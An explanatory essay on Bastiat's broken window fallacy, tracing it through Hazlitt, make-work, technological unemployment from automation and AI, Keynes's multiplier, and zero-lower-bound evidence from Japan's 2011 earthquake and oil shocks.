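# The broken window fallacy, make-work and automation

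## The broken window and the question it raises

The broken window fallacy is the mistake of counting the work that follows a loss as a gain to society. When a storm, a fire or a careless child destroys something, other people earn money by replacing it, and onlookers conclude that the economy has gained. The name comes from a story in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, a pamphlet that the French economist and legislator Frédéric Bastiat published in July 1850. Economists still use the story when they argue about wars, disasters, tariffs and public works. It also bears on artificial intelligence, because a machine that takes work away raises the reverse question of whether losing work is a loss to society.

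### The owner, the glazier and the shoemaker

In Bastiat's story, Jacques Bonhomme's son breaks a pane of glass. Jacques is furious, and the bystanders all console him by saying that such accidents keep production moving. They ask what glaziers would do if nobody ever broke a window. The repair costs six francs. Bastiat agrees with the bystanders about the effects they can see. The glazier replaces the pane, earns the six francs and is silently grateful to the child.

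The crowd cannot see the other use of the money. Jacques's shoes are worn down at the heel, and if the window had not been broken, he might have spent the six francs on a new pair (or on a book for his library). The third character in the story is the shoemaker, who loses a sale and will probably never know it. The crowd doesn't think of him because nothing visible happens to him.

| | Pane broken | Pane intact |
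|---|---|---|
| Jacques spends | 6 francs | 6 francs |
| The glazier takes in | 6 francs | nothing |
| The shoemaker takes in | nothing | 6 francs |
| Jacques ends up with | a window | a window and new shoes |

Tradesmen as a group take in six francs whether or not the window breaks, so Bastiat concludes that the breakage makes no difference to national output or employment. But the glazier's gain only cancels the shoemaker's loss, so nothing offsets the loss to Jacques. Since Jacques is part of society, Bastiat draws the general rule that "Society loses the value of objects destroyed to no purpose".

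The pane is back in its frame by evening, so the physical loss is the shoes Jacques would otherwise have bought. The glass and the glazier's afternoon only returned him to where he stood that morning, whereas the leather and the shoemaker's afternoon would have left him better off. The loss is six francs whether one counts the pane or the shoes. The rule covers only things destroyed "to no purpose", so it does not apply to someone who knocks out a draughty old window to fit a better one, having presumably weighed the old pane against the new.

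Bastiat campaigned for free trade, and he named as opponents the protectionist journal *Le Moniteur industriel* and the vicomte de Saint-Chamans, a former deputy. He wrote that Saint-Chamans had calculated what industry would gain from the burning of Paris, but he misremembered. Saint-Chamans had written about the Great Fire of London, and had put the nation's net gain at about a million pounds. The pamphlet came out more than a year late. Bastiat lost the manuscript when he moved house, then wrote a second version and burned it because he thought it was too serious. The surviving text is his third attempt, and he died about six months after it appeared. Over twelve chapters, he applies the same accounting to disbanded soldiers, taxes, theatres, public works, import bans and machines.

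### How the story spread

Many English-speaking readers know the window from the American journalist Henry Hazlitt's retelling in *Economics in One Lesson* (1946). A young hoodlum throws a brick through a baker's window, the new glass costs $50, and the unseen loser is a tailor who would have sold the baker a suit. In his preface, Hazlitt described the book as a modernised and extended Bastiat. Its one lesson is to consider a policy's later effects as well as its immediate ones, and its effects on everybody as well as on the group it favours. The book has sold nearly a million copies and exists in at least ten languages, according to *Henry Hazlitt*, a profile by the Mises Institute, which shares his free-market views. The Foundation for Economic Education also reprinted the window chapter as a clipping in 1959.

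Hazlitt's 1946 retelling was meant to refute the popular form of the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who wanted governments to spend in slumps. Crooked Timber's *Hazlitt, Keynes and the glazier's fallacy* (2014) makes this point and notes that Keynes's ideas were then new and influential. Its author, the economist John Quiggin, was writing a book-length reply to Hazlitt. Quiggin takes Hazlitt's one lesson to be that prices are opportunity costs. He adds a second lesson, that without the right government policy, market prices can misstate what society as a whole gives up. On that view, the $50 on the glazier's bill may be the wrong figure, and the conclusion depends on finding the right one.

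### Employment, spending, output and wealth

The bystanders slide between four different things, from employment (the glazier has a job to do) to spending (money circulates) to output (industry is busier) to wealth (so the accident was a good thing). Employment is the number of people in work. Spending is money changing hands. Output is what people produce in a period. The usual measure is gross domestic product, or GDP, which is the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in that period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives the American version of that definition. "Final" means that a loaf counts, but the flour the baker bought does not count a second time. Wealth is the stock of useful things and capacities a society has at a given moment, including its windows, its roads and what its people know how to do.

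Jobs, output, spending and wealth can move in different directions. American manufacturing employment peaked at 19.4 million in 1979. Over the next forty years, according to Hoover Institution figures, manufacturing output rose 98 percent while the number of jobs fell 34 percent, to 12.8 million. Productivity, which means output per worker or per hour of work, about tripled. A baker who makes 40 loaves an hour by hand and 120 with a machine has also tripled her productivity. Spending can rise without output rising. If every price doubles, a town spends twice as much on the same loaves. High output also doesn't always add to wealth. A village that spends the summer rebuilding barns that burned in spring has high output that year but ends it with roughly the barns it had before the fire.

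Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing that the same money, labour or materials would otherwise have produced. If a council sends its only road crew to clear up after vandals, the opportunity cost is the value of the pothole repairs the crew would have done that day. That value can be large even when the crew earns the same wages on either job.

Induced work is work that exists only because something was broken, prohibited, made harder or newly necessary. A locksmith's visit after someone loses a key is induced work. So is some of the iron-making in another of Bastiat's chapters, where a French ironmaster persuades the legislature to ban cheaper Belgian iron. Before the ban, Jacques has fifteen francs, buys a quintal of iron for ten and spends the other five on a book. After the ban, he pays fifteen for the iron and goes without the book. French ironworkers gain work at the bookseller's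 expense, just as the glazier gains at the shoemaker's. Induced work can still be worth having. An electrician who fits smoke alarms because a new law requires them is doing induced work that may save lives.

Make-work is a narrower category of induced work whose purpose is to employ people, whatever it produces, as when a foreman has idle workers move a gravel heap across the yard and back. Hazlitt collected examples from testimony that Corwin Edwards gave for the United States Department of Justice in 1941. In Houston, plumbers would install ready-threaded pipe only after someone had cut the thread off one end and cut a new one on site. In several cities, building sites with temporary lighting had to keep a full-time electrician, who might only throw a switch each morning and evening. These accusations came from the side that wanted to stop the practices, and Hazlitt chose them for effect,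 but they still illustrate make-work exactly, since the plumbers worked more hours and the building got the same pipe.

The economist Alan Blinder, whom Caplan quotes in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, says a country can create jobs by having more useful work to do, or by making each worker less productive, so that the same goods take more labour. Blinder calls the second way "the path to rags, not riches". Caplan, also an economist, argues that most people miss this distinction, and he calls their tendency to undervalue saving labour "make-work bias". His evidence is a survey that put the same questions to 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public worried much more than the economists about companies cutting staff, and had more reservations about technology in the workplace, though on balance it favoured the technology.

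Caplan found that differences in personal circumstances, such as income and job security, explained less than 20 percent of the gap between the two groups across the survey. This weakens the objection that economists worry less because their own jobs are secure. The finding does not show that every worried respondent had confused jobs with wealth, since some may have cared more about the people laid off.

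### The same argument in reverse

Suppose the people of a town break a hundred panes a year and pay the glazier 600 francs to replace them. Then someone invents unbreakable glass, and the glazier loses that income. If the bystanders were right that a hundred breakages make the town richer, the invention has made it poorer, and the town should ban the new glass.

The philosopher Michael Huemer draws this parallel in *In Praise of Job Destruction*, a Fake Nous essay defending job-destroying AI. He argues that calling it good to break a window is basically calling it bad to stop people from breaking windows, and that the common complaint that a new technology "destroys jobs" has the same structure. Hazlitt had already taken this complaint to an absurd conclusion, using figures from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A workman unfamiliar with pin-making machinery could make between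 one and twenty pins a day, while a worker using it could make 4,800. If machines simply removed jobs, the pin trade would already have put up to 4,799 of every 4,800 workers out of work, an unemployment rate of 99.98 percent.

So anyone who rejects the bystanders' cheerfulness has to give up the complaint that needing less labour for the same result is in itself a loss. Other complaints against machines remain, because the reversal doesn't settle whether the glazier finds another living or how long that takes him. Hazlitt, who scorns "technophobes", reports that when stocking frames came in, most of the 50,000 English stocking knitters and their families took forty years to emerge fully from hunger and misery. He concedes that the men who smashed the frames were acting rationally as far as their own futures went. He adds that by the end of the nineteenth century the stocking industry employed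 at least a hundred people for every one it had employed at the start of the century. But forty years is a working life, so few of those later jobs can have gone to the original knitters.

Keynes named this danger technological unemployment. He tried out the idea in talks in 1928 and expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, which a British weekly printed that October, during the slump. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people discover ways of economising on labour faster than they find new uses for it. Whether a machine causes it therefore depends on how quickly new work appears as well as on how much labour the machine saves. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, stresses that Keynes distinguished it from the unemployment caused by temporary economic breakdowns, which he took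 up in his *General Theory* of 1936.

Keynes was optimistic about technological unemployment. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high. He also expected people to stop wanting more work. He thought that relative needs, which people feel only as a wish to outdo their neighbours, may have no limit, but that absolute needs can be met. People who have met them would rather spend their energies on something other than earning, and might share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. In that case much of the saved labour would become free time instead of moving to other trades, and total hours worked would fall even though people were better off.

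### Richer than what, by which measure, and for whom?

In *AI, Unemployment and Work* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compares a future in which AI causes 40 percent unemployment with one in which it leads to a three-day week. Total hours worked would be roughly the same, since 60 percent of people working five days put in as many hours as everyone working three. But with 40 percent unemployment, many people would have no wages. Tabarrok thinks the three-day week is achievable, because American working hours fell from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today without a matching rise in unemployment.

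Employers may instead use the time saved to get more work done. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who had cut an eight-hour job to two hours and saw a chance to get twenty hours' worth of work done. The time a machine saves can thus lead to layoffs, more leisure or more output, and the productivity figure alone is not enough to tell which.

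People in the wider debate over AI and jobs also disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Fortune (2026) contrasts the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the most optimistic voices, with the economist Anton Korinek. Korinek argues that if developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Someone who expects another Industrial Revolution can point to the textile trades. If Korinek's premise holds, that comparison fails because machines might do the new work as well.

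The answerable question is therefore whether a society, or some group within it, is richer or poorer, by a stated measure, than it would have been in a stated alternative. For the window, the alternative is the same day with the pane intact. Compared with that day, wealth is down by six francs, while employment, spending and output are unchanged. The glazier is better off, the shoemaker is worse off, and Jacques goes without a pair of shoes. If Jacques would otherwise have left the six francs in a drawer, and the glazier had no other customer that week, several of these results change.

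## Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

The comparison that put Jacques six francs down works for any event that creates or removes work, and it fits on one line:

*change in wealth = product − opportunity cost − destruction*

The product is the value of what the work yields, and destruction is the value of whatever the event ruined. For the window, the product is a new pane worth six francs, the opportunity cost is a pair of shoes worth six francs, and the destruction is the old pane, which was as good as the new one:

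6 − 6 − 6 = −6 francs

The payment itself drops out, since the francs only move from one pocket to another.

Although the glazier can't make shoes, the broken window still costs the town about six francs if he and the shoemaker both have more work than they can handle. The new order only delays someone else's less urgent repair, as Crooked Timber points out, and the shoemaker sells the pair to another customer for slightly less. The town is therefore short of one sound window instead of one pair of shoes.

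### Soldiers at Metz

In his next chapter, Bastiat applies the comparison to a case in which nothing breaks. A deputy proposes to discharge 100,000 soldiers and save the taxpayers 100 million francs. Another deputy objects that work is short everywhere, that the discharged men will drive down wages, and that the army's suppliers of wine, clothing and weapons will lose their trade.

Bastiat shrinks the question to one man and a thousand francs. Recruiters take the man from a village, and tax collectors take the thousand francs that used to pay for his work. Both go to Metz, a garrison town, where the money keeps the man for a year. He spends it there much as he would have spent it at home, so the shopkeepers of Metz gain what the village shopkeepers lose. But in the village he would have dug and ploughed for three hundred days, and at Metz he turns his head to the left and the right. If the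 country has no need of the drill, the account for one man is

0 − 1,000 − 0 = −1,000 francs a year

and for 100,000 men the loss is 100 million. It is tempting to add the tax to the lost ploughing and report a loss twice as large. But the thousand francs still exist, in the tills of Metz, and only the ploughing has gone.

Bastiat's numbers were realistic. The army budget of May 1849 covered 389,967 men and cost about 346 million francs, or nearly 900 francs a man, so his imaginary deputy was proposing to send home about a quarter of the army. As vice-president of the National Assembly's finance committee, Bastiat had access to such figures.

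Bastiat answers the fear about wages by saying that discharging 100,000 soldiers adds them to the labour market but, at the same moment, returns to taxpayers the 100 million francs that can hire them. This holds only if taxpayers spend the money on work that former soldiers can do, in places they can reach. Some of the men might wait months for a job. Bastiat makes a stronger argument when he asks why France doesn't enlist every man it has, if soldiering enriches a nation by employing people.

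An army can still be worthwhile on this accounting, and Bastiat calls security a nation's greatest asset. If France needs the 100,000 men to keep out invaders, then their year at Metz produces security, which may or may not be worth what it costs. If the security each man provides is valued at 1,500 francs a year, the account comes to 1,500 − 1,000 − 0 = +500. If it is valued at 200, the account comes to −800. Bastiat doesn't dispute how much security is worth. He objects only when people count the expense itself as a benefit because somebody lives off it.

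Bastiat compares an official who does something useful for Jacques to a shoemaker who supplies him with shoes, and Jacques has no complaint. But Bastiat also imagines a farmer who has agreed to pay a labourer five francs to dig a drainage ditch. The tax collector takes the five francs, and a minister has an extra dish at dinner. The caterer in Paris gains what the labourer loses, and output is the same because a five-franc dish replaces a five-franc ditch. A year later the dinner is gone and the field still floods. Two uses of labour can therefore add the same amount to a year's output but different amounts to wealth, because one produces something that lasts.

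### Where the comparison goes wrong

The bystanders count only the person who gets the work. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine did the same when he defended a subsidy of 60,000 francs for the theatres by arguing that they fed some 80,000 workers. Bastiat assumes, for the sake of argument, that every franc will reach the painters, costume makers and hairdressers. He argues that without the subsidy, taxpayers would have spent the money on the work of ploughmen, carpenters and blacksmiths. He accepts that there are serious arguments for subsidising the arts, but denies that employment is one of them.

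Another mistake is to count the same money again each time it changes hands. The crowd in Hazlitt's story reasons that the glazier will spend the $50 he earns from the baker's window with other merchants, who will spend it with others, and so on without end, so the boy who threw the brick is a public benefactor. Bastiat had already dealt with this mistake in two newspaper articles in 1847, translated in *Economic Sophisms and “What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen”* (Bastiat 2016).

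In one example, an ironmaster pays a woodcutter two francs a week for one day's chopping. The woodcutter blunts his axe and offers to chop the same wood in two days for four francs. The ironmaster objects that the extra two francs would come out of the wages of Jacques, his gardener. The woodcutter replies that he will spend the extra money at the café, and the café owner's gain will make up for the gardener's loss. But the gardener would have spent the two francs too, so the effects of the two men's spending cancel out, provided they spend equally quickly. The overall result is the same amount of wood and an untended garden, a net loss of two francs (0 − 2 − 0 = −2).

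The other article describes a subtler kind of double counting. A ban on English knives lets a French cutler charge three francs for a knife that used to cost two. The buyer is a franc worse off, and so is the bookseller who would have had that franc. Defenders of the ban say that the cutler's extra franc makes up for the buyer's loss, and when someone mentions the bookseller, they say the same franc makes up for his, though it can cover only one of the two losses.

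A comparison that counts only one town also misses losses elsewhere. Bastiat concedes that anyone who looks only at Metz is right "a hundredfold" about the benefits of a garrison. The same thing happens after a disaster. Suppose a fire destroys houses worth 100,000 francs, an insurer in another city pays for the rebuilding, and the national government adds a grant of 20,000. The town gets its houses back and is 20,000 francs ahead. The rest of the country has paid out 120,000, so the country as a whole has lost 100,000. The town's mayor can truthfully report a gain and the finance minister a loss, as long as each says whose wealth they mean.

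### When the owner works longer to pay for the repair

Bastiat assumes that Jacques gives up the shoes, but he could keep them by working a few extra evenings and earning another six francs. Those evenings add six francs to what the town produces, and the account becomes

12 − 6 − 6 = 0

The town has as many useful things as if the pane had never broken, and its output is higher. Hazlitt allows for this in a parenthesis. He writes that extra business in one trade must mean less in another, "except insofar as productive energies may be generally stimulated" by want and urgency.

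A reader's comment under Econlib's *Did Taylor Swift Juice the Economy* (2024) raises the same exception to the usual argument that money spent on concert tickets would have gone to something else. The commenter imagines a fan who needs $2,500 for tickets, travel and a hotel, and who takes a second job or works overtime instead of cutting back elsewhere. Output does rise in that case, and the fan is better off because they wanted the concert more than the free evenings. Jacques also gives up his evenings, but only to replace a window he already had.

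He therefore loses free time instead of shoes. His choices show that the lost evenings were worth more to him than a book but less than the shoes. Before the accident, he stayed at home when he could have worked those evenings to buy the book. After it, he gave them up to keep the shoes. The account includes this loss only if it counts free time among the things his hours would otherwise have yielded.

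In *The Broken-Window Fallacy* (Mises Daily, 2011), the economist Robert Murphy uses a harsher example, adapted from Hazlitt. Jim sees his neighbour in a lounge chair with a martini and sets the neighbour's house on fire, and the neighbour spends the next hour fighting the flames. Murphy thinks nobody would call that hour of labour the bright side of the fire. He argues that extra hours worked after a disaster are one of its costs, because people work to have things and the disaster makes them work more for the same things. This is right for people who already had as much work as they wanted. It is less convincing for a builder who has been looking for work for months and did not choose his free time.

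### Old panes and better ones

Six francs for the old pane was the right figure only because the old pane was as good as new. Suppose a pane lasts twenty years and loses value evenly. One with ten years left is worth three francs, and breaking it gives

6 − 6 − 3 = −3 francs

Jacques still pays the glazier six francs, which makes the loss feel larger than it is, but the new pane will last ten years longer than the old one would have. If the old pane has only one year left, the loss falls to 30 centimes. If the glazier has already arrived to replace it, the loss is close to nothing. So the objection that the window was due for replacement anyway is sound, but it can only reduce the loss towards zero, not turn it into a gain.

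Some people go further and claim that the replacement will be better than the original. *Remaindered* (Ryan, 2008) describes this as a fallacy that people bring up after natural disasters, partly to comfort the victims. They argue that new equipment is more efficient than old, and that the extra efficiency more than makes up for what the disaster destroyed.

The sum can in fact come out either way. Take a mill with an old loom that would still yield benefits worth 2,000 francs over the rest of its life. A new loom costs 5,000 francs to build and will yield 6,500. If a fire destroys the old loom and the owner buys a new one, the change in wealth is

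6,500 − 5,000 − 2,000 = −500 francs

The mill has a much better loom, but the country is poorer. If the old loom had been worth only 1,000 francs, the country would instead have gained 500 francs. That gain would not have required a fire, because the owner could have scrapped the loom the day before and gained the same amount. This raises the question of why he had not already replaced it.

Perhaps the owner didn't know about the new looms or couldn't borrow 5,000 francs. In other cases, owners would have to act together. A street of timber houses would be safer in brick, for example, but nobody gains much by rebuilding a single house. Forced replacement can leave people richer than they would otherwise have been only in situations like these. Even then, a loan or an agreement among the neighbours would have brought the same improvement without a fire destroying everything else in the building.

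### The Great Fire of London

Saint-Chamans made the boldest of these claims, that the London fire of 1666 produced a gain of a million pounds. According to a note in the 2016 edition of Bastiat, Saint-Chamans was answering the free-market economist Joseph Droz, who had written that Europe would suffer severely, and for a long time, if it suddenly lost a large part of its accumulated capital. Saint-Chamans replied that London had lost an enormous amount of capital in the fire, quickly replaced it and gained overall. The note cites a treatise that Saint-Chamans published in 1852, two years after Bastiat's pamphlet. That book reworked his *Nouvel essai sur la richesse des nations* of 1824, where Bastiat presumably met the argument.

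Speedy replacement is no evidence of a gain. Suppose, to have round figures, that the fire destroyed £10 million of buildings and goods and that the rebuilding produced £11 million's worth. The new city is worth a million more than the old one, which looks like Saint-Chamans's million. But the account is

11 − opportunity cost − 10

and it comes to +1 only if the opportunity cost is zero. Every bricklayer, carter and load of timber would have had to be without any other use for as long as the rebuilding lasted. If the same people and materials would have produced even £1 million of other things, the gain has gone. If they would have produced as much elsewhere as they did in London, the nation is £10 million poorer.

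Three parts of his case may hold. He may have been right against Droz that a rich country can rebuild faster than people expect, though this concerns only how long rebuilding takes. Some of the new buildings were perhaps better than what their owners would otherwise have built. Some of the labour may also have been idle, which would lower the opportunity cost of rebuilding. None of these on its own comes close to a profit of a million pounds.

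Sullivan (2011), in *Bastiat's Broken Window Error*, makes a modern version of the argument. He accepts Bastiat's reasoning for an owner who lives on earnings and spends them. But he points out that Chicago was much more prosperous for decades after its great fire than before it, and that Johnstown, Pennsylvania, was more prosperous within a few years of its flood. He is comparing each city after its disaster with the same city before it, and a city that was growing before it burned would probably have been richer ten years later anyway. Testing Bastiat's reasoning requires an estimate of how Chicago would have done without the fire, for example by comparing it with places that didn't burn.

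### When total output stays the same

Bastiat's conclusion that the breakage leaves output and employment unchanged needs more assumptions than his conclusion that society loses the pane. Murphy, who sides with Bastiat, separates the two and notes that the conclusion about output assumes everyone already has work.

The comparison also depends on total spending being the same in both cases. Jacques must spend his six francs whether or not the pane breaks, and whoever receives them must be equally likely to spend them in either case. If he would otherwise have left the money in a drawer and the glazier would have had no work, the repair adds six francs to output, and the account is 6 − 0 − 6 = 0.

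On Crooked Timber, Quiggin extends Hazlitt's example of the baker. The glazier has been out of work so long that his clothes have worn out, and the tailor hoards whatever he earns. When the window breaks, the baker pays the glazier $50 to replace it and the glazier spends the money on a suit, so a window and a suit are produced. If the window stays whole, the baker buys the suit himself, the tailor hoards the money, and the glazier stays out of work, so only a suit is produced. In this story, as Quiggin concludes, the breakage raises both output and employment.

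He also admits that the glazier could be the miser and the tailor the free spender. Suppose this tailor would have bought a $50 table from a joiner, who then keeps the money. People would make a suit and a table if the window stayed intact, but only a new window if it broke.

| | Product if the window breaks | Product if it doesn't | Destruction | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazier and tailor both keep the money | $50 | $50 | $50 | −$50 |
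| Glazier spends, tailor hoards | $100 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Glazier hoards, tailor spends | $50 | $100 | $50 | −$100 |

Output stays the same only when the glazier and the tailor would do the same thing with the money. In the other rows it doubles or halves. The broken window is a $50 loss in every row, because how people spend doesn't change what was destroyed.

The row in which the glazier spends and the tailor hoards is Quiggin's own story, and its zero explains a disagreement in the comments under his post. One reader objected that nothing had increased, because the new suit would have existed anyway and the new window only replaces the old one. That is true of wealth, since the town has one window and one suit either way, though the glazier now wears the suit instead of the baker. But Quiggin's claim is about output and employment, so the objection does not refute it.

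Quiggin doesn't recommend smashing windows in a recession. Replacing a broken pane benefits society less than glazing a new shop, which would employ the same glazier without destroying anything first. Someone who breaks a window also can't know which row of the table the town is in, because that depends on who is short of work that week and who is holding on to cash.

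## Checking whether the workers and money were idle

The opportunity cost of a repair is almost zero if the glazier would otherwise have sat at home and the money stayed in a drawer. Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that a slump can put a whole country in this position. He wrote that "Pyramid-building, earthquakes, even wars may serve to increase wealth", which sounds like Saint-Chamans on the Great Fire.

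In the same chapter Keynes describes a scheme for ending unemployment. The Treasury fills old bottles with banknotes, buries them in disused coal mines and covers them with town rubbish. Private firms then bid for the right to dig them up. He thought this would probably make the country's income and capital wealth a good deal greater. The notes and holes themselves add nothing to wealth. The gain comes when the diggers spend their wages on bread and boots, because bakers and bootmakers who had been out of work then make more of both.

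Keynes qualified each remark. Earthquakes enrich a country, he wrote, only if its statesmen's training in economics keeps them from doing "anything better". He thought burying banknotes was better than nothing, but that it would be "more sensible to build houses and the like". So Keynes and Bastiat agree that a useful project beats a useless one. If nobody builds the houses, though, Bastiat expects the money to be spent elsewhere and the men to find other work, while Keynes thinks both may stay idle.

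Keynes also had an explanation for why governments so often choose useless projects. People judge a partly useful project by business standards, so a public improvement that earns less than the rate of interest looks like a loss. They don't apply that test to unemployment relief, because nobody expects it to earn anything, or to gold mining, although Keynes regarded it as digging holes in the ground. A new house also lowers the rent that the next house can fetch, which discourages further building, whereas a second pyramid is as good as the first.

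### What six francs can do in a slump

Keynes took the idea of the multiplier from the economist R. F. Kahn, who published it in 1931. The multiplier is the total rise in income divided by the rise in spending that started it. If people spend a share *c* of every extra franc they receive, the multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

which comes to 10 if they spend nine-tenths and 2 if they spend half.

Suppose that Jacques would have kept his six francs in a drawer, that all the tradesmen in town are short of work, and that each person who receives money spends half of it. The broken pane forces Jacques to spend the six francs. The glazier spends three of them at the baker's, the baker spends 1.50 at the tailor's, and so on:

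6 + 3 + 1.50 + 0.75 + … = 12 francs

Each person saves the other half, and those savings add up to 3 + 1.50 + 0.75 + … = 6 francs. The spending stops once other people have saved all six francs that Jacques took from his drawer.

If the window had not broken, the francs would have stayed in Jacques's drawer and none of the later purchases would have happened. Each purchase is a loaf or a coat made by somebody who had nothing else to do, so counting them all is not the double counting of Hazlitt's crowd.

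The account for the broken pane is therefore

12 − 0 − 6 = +6 francs

and society is six francs better off than if the pane had stayed whole and the money had stayed in the drawer. If Jacques leaves the pane alone and takes the six francs to the shoemaker, the same chain follows and nothing has broken:

12 − 0 − 0 = +12 francs

The same reasoning applies to the banknote scheme. If a digger earns six francs for unearthing notes, the digging produces nothing useful, but when the digger spends the six francs, others produce six francs' worth of goods.

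| What happens | Useful output | Destruction | Change in wealth | Change if workers value their free time at a third of their pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money stays in the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A digger earns six francs unearthing notes | 6 | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| Jacques replaces a broken pane | 12 | 6 | +6 | +2 |
| Jacques buys shoes | 12 | 0 | +12 | +8 |

Idle workers and idle money are a good reason to spend, but not to destroy anything. In that situation, breaking a window does as much good as digging for banknotes, because in both cases the first six francs' worth of work leaves nobody with anything new. Buying shoes leaves people six francs better off than replacing a broken pane, whatever share of their income they spend, because the respending is the same but the new pane only makes up for a loss.

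A fair objection to Bastiat is that Jacques was not going to buy the shoes. If a hailstorm breaks his window in that town in that week, +6 is right and Bastiat's −6 is wrong. But the objection only applies to accidents, since anyone who could order a breakage could order something useful instead, like the new shop in Quiggin's example.

The last column of the table subtracts the value of the workers' free time, which the first account leaves out. People who are out of work still have uses for their time, such as looking after children, growing food or looking for a better job. If the whole price of each item is somebody's pay, the chain takes 12 francs' worth of labour. If the workers value their free time at a third of their pay, they give up four francs' worth, and the gain from the broken pane drops from six francs to two. The gain is zero if they value it at half their pay, and above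 that the breakage is a loss again. The shoes remain a gain until the free time is worth as much as the wage. The shadow wage is what society gives up when a person takes a job, and Keynes thought it could be very low. He wrote that some labour may even be a benefit in itself to a man who has been out of work for a long time.

### How large the multiplier is

Keynes used multipliers larger than 2, but mostly as illustrations. He imagined a country where full employment means 10 million workers, and where people save more of each extra bit of income as employment rises. If only 5.2 million have jobs and the government hires 100,000 people for public works, total employment rises by 1.2 million. If 9 million have jobs, the same hiring raises it by only 200,000. He concluded that public works "even of doubtful utility" may pay for themselves many times over in a deep slump, partly by saving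 on relief, and that the case for them weakens as employment rises. Once everyone has work, extra spending only raises prices.

The contrast depends on Keynes's assumption about saving, for which he had little data. He used American figures compiled by the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate an actual multiplier of around 2.5, which was lower and steadier than he expected. He also noted that the multiplier can shrink because government borrowing pushes up interest rates and discourages private investment, because a spending programme alarms business owners, and because some of the new spending goes on imports, which employ foreigners. He thought the multiplier might be 2 or 3 for a country that imports a fifth of what it consumes and borrows to support its unemployed.

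The interest-rate offset matters most for judging a repair today, because central banks raise rates when they expect spending to push up prices. If the bank raises rates enough to cancel the extra spending, the respending after a disaster replaces other spending, and the national multiplier is close to zero.

### When losing capacity might raise output

Central banks cannot cut interest rates much below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. In some models, an economy stuck there produces more after losing some of its capacity and less after gaining some, which is a stranger result than Keynes's.

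Eggertsson (2010), in *The Paradox of Toil*, asks what happens if everyone suddenly wants to work more. Employment rises in normal times, but it falls at the zero lower bound when demand is falling and prices are under pressure. The extra job seekers push down wages, and firms cut their prices. People then expect falling prices, which raises the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), and the central bank cannot offset this by cutting its rate. People put off spending because their savings will buy more later, so firms sell less and hire fewer workers.

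The same steps run backwards after a disaster. An earthquake makes goods costlier to produce, people expect higher prices, the real interest rate drops, and they buy now instead of later. Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, puts the core of the simplest model in one line. Here *y* is how far today's output is above or below normal, *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation and *ρ* is the normal real rate:

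*y*(*t*) = −∫ [*i*(*s*) − *π*(*s*) − *ρ*] d*s*, from now (*s* = *t*) onwards

Output today is above normal by the total amount that the real interest rate will be below normal, added up over all future years. Suppose an earthquake adds half a percentage point to inflation for four years. If the central bank leaves its rate alone, the real rate is half a point below normal for four years, and output jumps by 2 percent. If the bank raises its rate by a full point, the real rate is half a point above normal for those years, and output drops by 2 percent.

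In a larger model of the same family, Wieland calculates that destroying 1 percent of the country's capital raises output by almost 2 percent if interest rates stay fixed. He opens his paper by quoting the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in September 2011 that in America's condition at the time "the broken windows fallacy ceases to be a fallacy".

Even in such a model, making up for the damage takes a lot of extra output. Suppose the country's buildings and machines are worth three years of output. Destroying 1 percent of them is a loss of 3 percent of a year's output, so a 2 percent boom would have to last eighteen months to make it up, and longer if we subtract anything for the time people spent working. Krugman was talking about spending and employment, and he could be right about both even if the country ended up poorer.

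Eggertsson himself noted that some readers would prefer to conclude that the paradox shows a fundamental weakness in the theory, and he expected the same paradox to appear in any model where spending determines output.

### The earthquake in Japan

The magnitude-9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 were a test of the theory, because Japanese interest rates were already close to zero. Wieland first checked that the theory's conditions held. Forecasters polled by Consensus Economics raised their inflation forecasts by 0.3 percentage points for 2011 and 0.2 points for 2012. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 1.30 to 1.22 percent in about a week, which means that investors did not expect the Bank of Japan to raise rates. The real interest rate therefore fell, and according to the model, output should have risen.

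Japan's industrial production fell 6.4 percent between February and March 2011, and its GDP did not regain its earlier peak until the first quarter of 2012. In February forecasters had expected the economy to grow 1.5 percent in 2011, but it shrank 0.4 percent. Part of that gap may have had other causes, so the change in forecasts over the first weeks is a better measure. By April forecasters had cut their 2011 forecast by 1.2 percentage points and raised their 2012 forecast by enough to recover half the loss, as one would expect if rebuilding adds to output later.

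One earthquake is a small sample, so Wieland also looked at oil. He used world data from 1973 to 2015 to predict each month's oil production from earlier production, economic activity and oil prices, and treated unexpected shortfalls as shocks. He then estimated how Japan responded in years when its interest rates were near zero. After a one-standard-deviation shortfall, people expected slightly more inflation, as the theory predicts. But industrial production fell 0.6 percent within two months, and unemployment was 0.09 percentage points higher after ten months. The drop in production was, if anything, larger than in years with normal interest rates, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

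The newest evidence on oil supports the opposite conclusion. *How Oil Shocks Propagate* (Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev, 2026) identifies news about oil supply from changes in oil futures prices on days when OPEC, the exporters' cartel, announced its production plans. It estimates that when such news raises the oil price by 10 percent, Japanese industrial production rises by about 1 percent after a year if interest rates are near zero, and falls by more than 1 percent otherwise. US industrial production rises by nearly 0.8 percent after sixteen months if rates are near zero, and falls by up to 0.9 percent otherwise.

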